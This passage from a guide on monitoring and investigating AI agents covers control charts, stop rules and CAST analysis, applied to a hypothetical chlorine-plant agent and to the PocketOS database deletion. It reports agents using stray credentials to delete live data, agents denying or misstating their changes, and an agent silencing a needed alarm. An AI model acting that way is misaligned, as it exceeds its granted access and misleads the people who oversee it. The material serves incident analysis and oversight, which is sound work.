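A change in the mix of tasks can look like a change in the agent. Suppose the agent gets 3% of routine tasks wrong and 13% of tasks involving wet detectors. In a dry week with 180 routine tasks and 20 wet ones, it makes eight mistakes on average. In a rainy week with 120 routine tasks and 80 wet ones, it makes 14, although it is no worse at either kind of work. A run of easy tasks can also hide a real decline, which is more dangerous. Separate charts for each kind of task solve this, but with 20 wet tasks a week, the upper limit for those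 would be about 36%, so a smaller rise in one week's error rate would not cross it.

The people or programs that mark mistakes may be unreliable. If the plant used a grader that missed a quarter of the mistakes and wrongly marked 1% of good work, the chart would still show about 4%, because the two errors happen to cancel. But if the true rate then doubled to 8%, the chart would show only 6.9%, and a signal would take four or five weeks instead of two. A language model used as a grader can also change when its supplier updates it, which would shift the charted rate even if the agent stayed the same. The plant can check for this by mixing a few old tasks with known answers into each week's batch.

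The worst gap is mistakes that nobody notices. If the agent silences a healthy detector and no gas leaks, the technician may never find out. In InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026), practitioners who run such systems also single out silent failures. A technician could catch some of these by examining ten randomly chosen tasks a week in full, including the alarm system's records. If 2% of tasks contained a hidden mistake, this would find one about every five weeks.

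### Agents with the same average

Two agents with the same 4% error rate can need very different supervision, because technicians can work around failures they can predict. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure reliability separately from average success, using twelve measures in four groups. They ran each task five times, reworded it in five ways and made tools fail 20% of the time.

| Group | What they measured | What they found |
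|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same | Agents chose similar actions in varying order; small models were often at least as consistent as large ones |
| Robustness | How much success falls when tools fail, data formats change or the request is reworded | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but rewording still hurt many of them |
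| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate and is higher for tasks that succeed, with one score that combines the two | Confidence matched the success rate better in newer models, but on one of the two benchmarks it was no better at picking out failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the worst breach is | The newest models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach |

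The overall score excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average. There are many measures, but the evidence is limited because one benchmark had only 26 usable tasks, a language model judged rule violations, and each benchmark used only one agent program.

On the customer service benchmark, most models' confidence gave almost no indication of which tasks had gone wrong. The chlorine plant should therefore compare its agent's confidence ratings with actual results before letting technicians skip reviewing the work orders that the agent rates as certain. The plant can measure consistency more easily, by comparing the tool calls and costs of the test tasks that the agent repeats every morning.

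### Warning signs that come before errors

An agent can break a rule and still complete its task. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's agent that skips an identity check because the caller already knows the booking number. The caller is the real customer, so nothing goes wrong, but a thief could use the same shortcut. An error count would record this near miss as a success.

The plant could track four such warning signs.

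| Measure | Normal level | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses: dangerous requests that the rule check refuses | 10 a year | A rise suggests that the agent's judgement has worsened |
| Overridden safeguards: times when someone switches off or bypasses a check | 1 a month | The rule is too strict, or people have stopped taking it seriously |
| Approval time | 40 seconds | At 5 seconds, technicians are probably not reading the request |
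| Tool calls per task | About 4 | The agent is stuck, has found a new method or is following a planted instruction |

Near misses are too rare to chart weekly, but the time between them is informative. If they average ten a year, the chance of three or more in any ten days is about 3 in 1,000, so a cluster like that deserves attention. A long gap also deserves attention, because the rule check may have stopped working. The plant can test for this by sending the check a fake dangerous request every month.

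Tool use varies even in healthy agents. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes three tool calls for one request and 47 for an identical one. The owner should read the records of the tasks with the most extreme tool use before concluding that anything is wrong.

Every extra measure also adds false alarms. If the plant ran both kinds of chart on ten measures, it would get about three false alarms a year, even if every measure was as well behaved as the error rate. That is manageable, but a hundred measures would give more than one false alarm every two weeks, and people would start ignoring the alarms.

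### Sorting alerts by severity

Large systems produce far more alerts than people can read, so some teams sort them with severity levels borrowed from FMEA. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* tested this on an agent system that audits company accounts. The test used 120 synthetic sets of ten documents, 100 of which each contained one planted error, plus error-free versions of those 100, for 220 runs in all. The monitors produced 10,453 findings. Fixed rules sent 10,210 minor ones to automatic tracking and 243 serious ones to people.

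The reduction is less impressive than it looks. Of the 243 serious findings, 220 came from a monitor that went off once in every run because the simulator had counted hidden computer files as missing documents. That left 23 for people to investigate. The study also did not check whether the findings were sorted correctly, for example by having auditors grade a sample of the minor ones.

The monitors could not tell the runs with planted errors from the clean ones. The audit system had two faults in how its parts were connected. It read every document as an invoice, and the part meant to compare documents received nothing to compare. These faults produced the same flood of findings whether or not the accounts contained an error. The study sensibly concludes that teams should start monitoring early and repair such faults first.

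However, the rules classed all 10,057 findings from the invoice fault as minor and sent them to tracking. Each was minor by itself, but together they showed the system could not do its job. A plant that sorts alerts this way also needs a rule that a person review any minor alert that appears on nearly every task. Most of the researchers work for Reins AI, which sells reliability services, so they have an interest in showing that monitoring brings benefits early.

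### Stop rules

At the top severity level in that study, the system halts and calls a person. Toyota's *production system* traces the same principle to its founder's looms, which from 1896 stopped automatically when a thread broke. On Toyota's assembly line, any worker can pull a cord to stop the line.

When a worker pulls the cord, a numbered lamp lights up and a supervisor comes to help, according to LeanBlog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026). The line keeps moving while they try to fix the problem. If they can't fix it in time, the line stops at the next fixed position, where every worker has finished a complete job.

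The fixed position suits an agent well. The stop procedure that failed the design review left alarms silent, so each stop rule has to specify a safe state. The delay is less suitable, because the maintenance agent could finish a dangerous task before a supervisor arrived. For anything that involves alarms, the stop should come before any discussion.

A stop rule for the plant needs a signal, someone or something with the power to stop the agent, a safe state, and a person who decides on the restart.

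| Signal | Who or what stops the agent | Safe state | Who restarts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks to silence the only working alarm in an occupied area, even if the rule check refuses | The alarm tool, immediately | No access to alarms; every silenced alarm is back on | The plant manager |
| The agent's log and the alarm system disagree about whether an alarm is on | The control program, immediately | The same | The agent's owner and a process safety engineer |
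| An error chart gives a signal | The agent's owner, within a day | The agent drafts work orders and a technician approves each one | The agent's owner |
| Anyone at the plant thinks that something is wrong | That person, with a button in the control room | No new tasks; every silenced alarm is back on | The shift supervisor if the cause is clear and harmless, otherwise the agent's owner |
| The monitoring data stop arriving | The control program, after an hour | No access to alarms; every silenced alarm is back on | The agent's owner |

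The automatic rules must run outside the agent, on records it cannot edit. The chart rule is milder than the others because a rise in wrong part numbers endangers nobody and some of the chart's signals will be false alarms.

The button rule is the easiest to write but the hardest to make work. LeanBlog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) cites a 2007 BBC report that workers at one Toyota plant pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a Ford plant pulled theirs about twice a week. Ford's workers were probably reluctant to pull the cord, since Toyota is unlikely to have had a thousand times as many problems. The article points out that a worker who pulls the cord immediately faces a lit lamp and an approaching supervisor, while the consequences of a missed defect come later and fall on somebody else.

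A night operator at the chlorine plant faces the same choice, with the added worry that technicians will have to take over the agent's 27 tasks a day. The manager can make the choice easier by thanking people for false alarms and keeping enough staff to do the work. The plant should also count how often people press the button. If nobody has pressed it for six months, the manager should ask the operators why before assuming the agent has been faultless.

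Restarting an agent after a repair needs more caution than leaving it running, because the repair may not have worked. The cumulative-sum chart can allow for this by starting the sum at half the signal level (five for the maintenance agent) instead of at zero. In the standard case that *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes, this cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from about 10 samples to 6, and makes false signals only slightly more common. The agent can return to work orders first and regain access to the alarms once the sum has fallen to zero.

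## Investigating failures and correcting their causes

A stop rule prevents further harm, but the agent's owner can't repair the agent without knowing why it went wrong. Suppose that one night the maintenance agent silences detector 4 for a repair, although detector 5, the only other detector in the area, is out of service. An operator notices an hour later and switches the alarm back on. No chlorine has leaked, so this is a near miss. (The details are invented.)

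### The procedure

1. Secure the evidence before anyone restarts the agent. An engineer copies the text the model received, its reasoning, every tool call and result, the agent's notes and the alarm system's own records. The engineer also saves the baseline in force that night. The plant needs its own logs because suppliers delete theirs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers have agreements under which it stores nothing.
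2. Build a timeline that starts well before the incident. Detector 5 broke on Monday, a technician removed it on Tuesday without updating the equipment record, and the agent acted on Thursday. The protocol in *When Errors Become Narratives* asks why a failure happened now and not earlier, which means finding the older conditions that coincided for the first time. It also asks for a trigger (here, the fault in detector 4), an amplifier that spread the problem (the record that both the agent and the rule check consulted) and a concealer that hid it (a log in which everything looked normal).
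3. Go through the safeguards and note whether each was missing, failed, or worked but was not enough.
4. Ask why each decision made sense at the time, using only what the person or program had to go on.
5. Give each corrective action an owner and a date, and prefer actions near the top of the hierarchy of controls.
6. Return months later to check that the actions still work.

The fourth step depends on honest answers. *Handbook for Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* (Wood and Allford, 2025) recommends separating an investigation meant for learning from one meant to establish who was responsible, because people who fear punishment hide the truth. The technician who forgot to update the record can best explain why this step is easy to miss.

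### Errors as a starting point

"The model made a mistake" doesn't explain why one mistake was enough to leave an area without an alarm, though it may be true of that night. "The technician should have checked" doesn't explain it either. Entropic Thoughts' *Root Cause Analysis?*, a summary of Leveson's handbook on accident analysis, warns that such sentences usually rely on facts people learned only afterwards. The technician who approved the request saw a record that listed detector 5 as working.

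In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) separates three levels of causes: the events themselves, the conditions that directly produced them, and systemic causes such as poor training or missing feedback. Her example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. During a restart, operators kept heating a reactor that was already too hot and did not respond to alarms. But nobody had trained them to start up the plant, and they thought the alarms were normal during a restart. Both operators and designers believed that the liquid in the reactor could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. Replacing the operators would not have fixed any of these problems.

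The choice of model still matters. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave six small models database tasks that contained hazards. With the databases' default settings, 3.0% to 16.8% of trials ended in permanent loss of protected data, depending on the model. Replacing a poor model can therefore be a sensible corrective action, but even the best of the six sometimes destroyed data.

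### PocketOS: the facts

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. In April 2026 it kept its live database with Railway, a cloud provider. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) is the founder's account, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) is Railway's response. The two accounts agree on most of the events.

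On Friday 24 April, a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. To do this it needed a token, a password that programs use, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent made a single call to Railway's programming interface (API) and in nine seconds deleted the volume that held the live database. The backups that Crane could see also disappeared, and his latest other copy was three months old.

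On Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway did recover the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement of 27 April. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster.

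Crane writes that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. A narrower token might not have saved the database, because managing live web addresses requires access to the live environment, and none of the tokens Abdelwahab describes is limited to one kind of command.

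Neither account explains why the agent picked that volume. The agent's log from before the deletion might show the reason, but neither company published it. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

### Why the agent's confession is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and presents its reply as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given.

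The model wrote that answer by continuing a text that already contained the deletion, the rules and an accusing question. It had no record of its motives apart from any reasoning still in that text. It was likely to list broken rules whatever had caused the deletion. Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts is better evidence, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always reflect how the model reached its decision.

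Agents can also be wrong about plain facts. In July 2025, Replit's agent told a user that a rollback of the deleted database was impossible, but the rollback worked. In Kaya and colleagues' experiment, the agent left no usable account in at least 20% of the trials in which it did damage, mostly because it ran out of turns first. In at least 4% of the reports it wrote, the agent missed or denied the change. These figures come from small models, and larger ones may report better.

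An investigator can still use a confession for leads. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation, and an investigator could check that claim against a log of the agent's tool calls.

### A chain of "why" questions

The simplest method of root-cause analysis is to keep asking why:

1. Why did the data disappear? The agent deleted the live volume.
2. Why did it do that? It was trying to fix a credential problem and apparently took the volume for a test copy.
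3. Why was it able to? It found a token with access to the whole account.
4. Why did that token exist? Crane needed one for web addresses and did not know how much else it could do.
5. Why didn't he know? Railway's page for creating tokens did not make it clear.

The root cause would then be a confusing web page, and the corrective action would be better labels. Every answer is reasonable, but each question had several answers and the chain followed only one. Asking why Crane couldn't restore the data would have led to the backups, and asking why the deletion took effect immediately would have led to the API. Entropic Thoughts objects that such a method lets people find a convenient target, fix it and declare the problem solved.

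The method is good enough for minor incidents. If the maintenance agent orders the wrong spare part, investigators will probably find something worth fixing by spending ten minutes on the five questions.

### The same case with CAST

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the investigation method that accompanies STPA. It uses the same control diagram but works backwards from a loss that has happened. Walsh, Schulker and Davison (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, carry it out in five steps: assemble the basic facts, draw the control structure, analyse each component's role in the loss, find flaws in the structure as a whole, and plan improvements.

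One analysis examined a program that chose patients for extra care. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. The program predicted the cost of care instead of the need for it. The analysis also found that the administrators who approved the program got no feedback on how well it worked, and that the doctors trusted it and shared some of its bias.

The loss at PocketOS was that, for more than a day, rental firms could not use their records. The hazard, which existed before any agent was involved, was that one command could remove the live data and every copy the customer could restore. Two constraints follow from this hazard: no single command may destroy live data beyond recovery, and the company must be able to restore the data quickly.

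In the control structure, Crane gives the agent tasks and rules, the agent sends commands to Railway's API, and the API controls the volumes. Cursor and Railway design the tools in between. In CAST, as described in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, the analyst identifies each component's safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the context and any flaws in its picture of the system. The table gives a shortened version of this analysis.

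| Component | Part in the loss | Why it made sense at the time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | It used a stray token to delete a volume | By its own account, it assumed the deletion would affect only staging; the rule it quoted covered destructive git commands (for managing code) but did not mention volumes |
| Crane | He left the token where the agent could read it and had no recent copy outside Railway | He thought the token was for web addresses, and Railway offered backups as protection |
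| Railway's API designers | They let one call delete a volume immediately | Customers' scripts relied on commands that run as soon as they arrive |
| Railway's support staff | They answered an earlier complaint, but the API stayed the same | The documentation said that deletion was permanent, so the loss probably looked like the customer's error |
| Cursor | Its written rules did not stop the command | Unknown; an investigator would have to ask |

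The fourth step is to examine how these parts fit together. The token's permissions did not match its purpose, and nothing limited what a program that found it could do with it. Other agents have also used stray credentials. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a database and gave agents restricted accounts. Most agents never came across the password, but one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them.

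The staging and live systems were nominally separate, but while working on a staging task, the agent could reach the live database through a file it had access to. The only safeguard was the agent's belief about which volume it was deleting.

The data and its backups shared a common cause of failure, since one command removed both. The off-site copies survived, but according to Abdelwahab, the deletion also made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website. Crane therefore had no feedback that recovery was possible, which probably prolonged the crisis.

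Whether Railway required confirmation before deleting a volume depended on how the command was sent. A person who deleted a volume on its website had 48 hours to undo it, while a program's deletion took effect immediately and without confirmation. Crane wants deletions to require a confirmation that an agent cannot supply. A delay suits this case better, because automated scripts cannot answer confirmation questions and people approve familiar ones out of habit.

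CAST analysts also ask what the organisation had learned from earlier incidents. On 13 April, 11 days earlier, a Railway customer had deleted the wrong volume through the same command and lost live data. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window covered only the website and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". The forum software later marked the thread as solved. Wood and Allford describe a much worse case of the same kind. Months before the 2015 warehouse explosion in Tianjin, China, which killed 165 people, the site had a similar incident without serious consequences, and the operator made no effort to learn from it.

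This analysis relies on public statements by two parties with their own interests to protect. Crane had contacted lawyers, and Railway was defending its product. A full investigation would interview the people listed in the table, including whoever decided that the API needed no delay. That would take days, so a plant should use CAST only for incidents that hurt someone or could have.

### Changing the design or adding warnings

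Railway's main correction was a design change that delays deletions through the API, and the deletion of backups, by 48 hours. The delay protects the data whether the command comes from an agent, a script or an engineer. It still seems to be in force. In August 2026, a customer complained that a volume had not been deleted and was told that nobody could shorten the 48 hours (*Detached volume cannot be deleted*, 2026). Confirming that the data can be recovered would require a trial restoration.

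Abdelwahab's only promise about tokens was to review how clearly the website presents each level of access. Clearer descriptions would help people choose, but they are close to a warning label, and a stray token would still give as much access as before. In September, Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) announced isolated machines for coding agents, though it didn't present them as a response to PocketOS. Customers can connect these machines to their existing databases, and an agent connected to the live database is no longer isolated from it.

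All five of Crane's demands are for suppliers. A CAST analysis would add two for PocketOS: to keep tokens out of files that an agent can read, and to keep a tested copy of the data with a different company. In Kaya and colleagues' scripted tests of four common databases, the backup set-ups that the vendors recommend restored the protected data after every loss.

After the deletion in July 2025, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was starting to separate development and live databases automatically. This is a strong correction because an agent that can reach only the development database cannot damage the live one, even if it makes a mistake. Replit also announced a mode in which the agent plans without changing anything, but this protects only users who remember to switch it on.

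Prisma's database tool used to ask developers whether to reset a database and lose all the data, and they could agree with one keystroke. Version 6.5 stopped offering the reset. Version 6.15 blocks the most destructive commands from an agent until a person consents, which works only if the tool detects that an agent is using it. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) attributes such disasters to the tool instead of the agent, and presents version 8 as a redesign in which nobody can start the catastrophic action. Madden is promoting the new version, and an agent with the database password could still bypass Prisma. But the changes go in the right direction, since each relies less on somebody reading a warning.

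### Returning the findings to the design

Quality managers organise corrections in a cycle of plan, do, check and act, which Deming developed from Shewhart's ideas. The cycle for detector 5 at the chlorine plant could run as follows.

- Plan: the engineers add a scenario to the STPA in which the equipment record lists a removed detector as working. They propose that the alarm tool test the second detector directly, and predict that it would have refused the request.
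- Do: they make the change in one building, through the ordinary change procedure.
- Check: they add the night's events to the frozen test set and confirm that the old version fails the new case and the changed one passes.
- Act: if the prediction holds, the new tool becomes part of the baseline everywhere. Otherwise they return to the plan.

The engineers should also find out whether the scenario was already in the hazard analysis. If it was, they need to know why nobody acted on it. If it wasn't, other scenarios that depend on the same record may be missing too.

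A drill is a better test of a correction than waiting for another incident. If the old fault caused an average of one incident a year, there would be a 78% chance of three months without one even if the correction did nothing. In a drill, the engineers could take a detector out of service without updating the record, post a person with a portable detector, and see whether the tool rejects the agent's request.

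### Near misses and public reports

The plant learned about detector 5 because an operator reported it. In aviation, the Aviation Safety Reporting System has made such reporting easy since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, warn the authorities about urgent hazards and publish the rest in a database. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for someone who reports a violation within ten days, if it was unintentional and involved no crime or accident.

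Voluntary reports show what can go wrong but not how often. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) points out that NASA itself says these reports cannot give a total frequency or a reliable trend. More reports at the plant could mean that the agent is getting worse or that operators have begun to trust the reporting system.

AI has nothing comparable for near misses. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 public records of incidents and demonstrated weaknesses involving agents. Of these, 92 were failures without an attacker, and 87 of those caused real harm. The other five were near misses or uncertain cases. Near misses are presumably far more common than harm, but companies have little reason to publish an error that hurt nobody.

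The older databases are broader but contain less detail. The AI Incident Database lists PocketOS as incident 1469, and the OECD's incident monitor also has an entry. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) mentions "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. Ezell and colleagues note that such databases rely on news articles and voluntary reports, so they lack the logs, versions and tool records that an investigator needs.

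The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a draft of the accompanying code of practice asked for the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, the EU had not said how to do a root-cause analysis. The duty also covers only serious incidents, so it would not require anyone to report a silenced alarm that hurt nobody.

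Companies keep repeating one another's accidents. In July 2026, a year after Replit began separating its databases, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reported that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one. This time the backups saved only part of the data.
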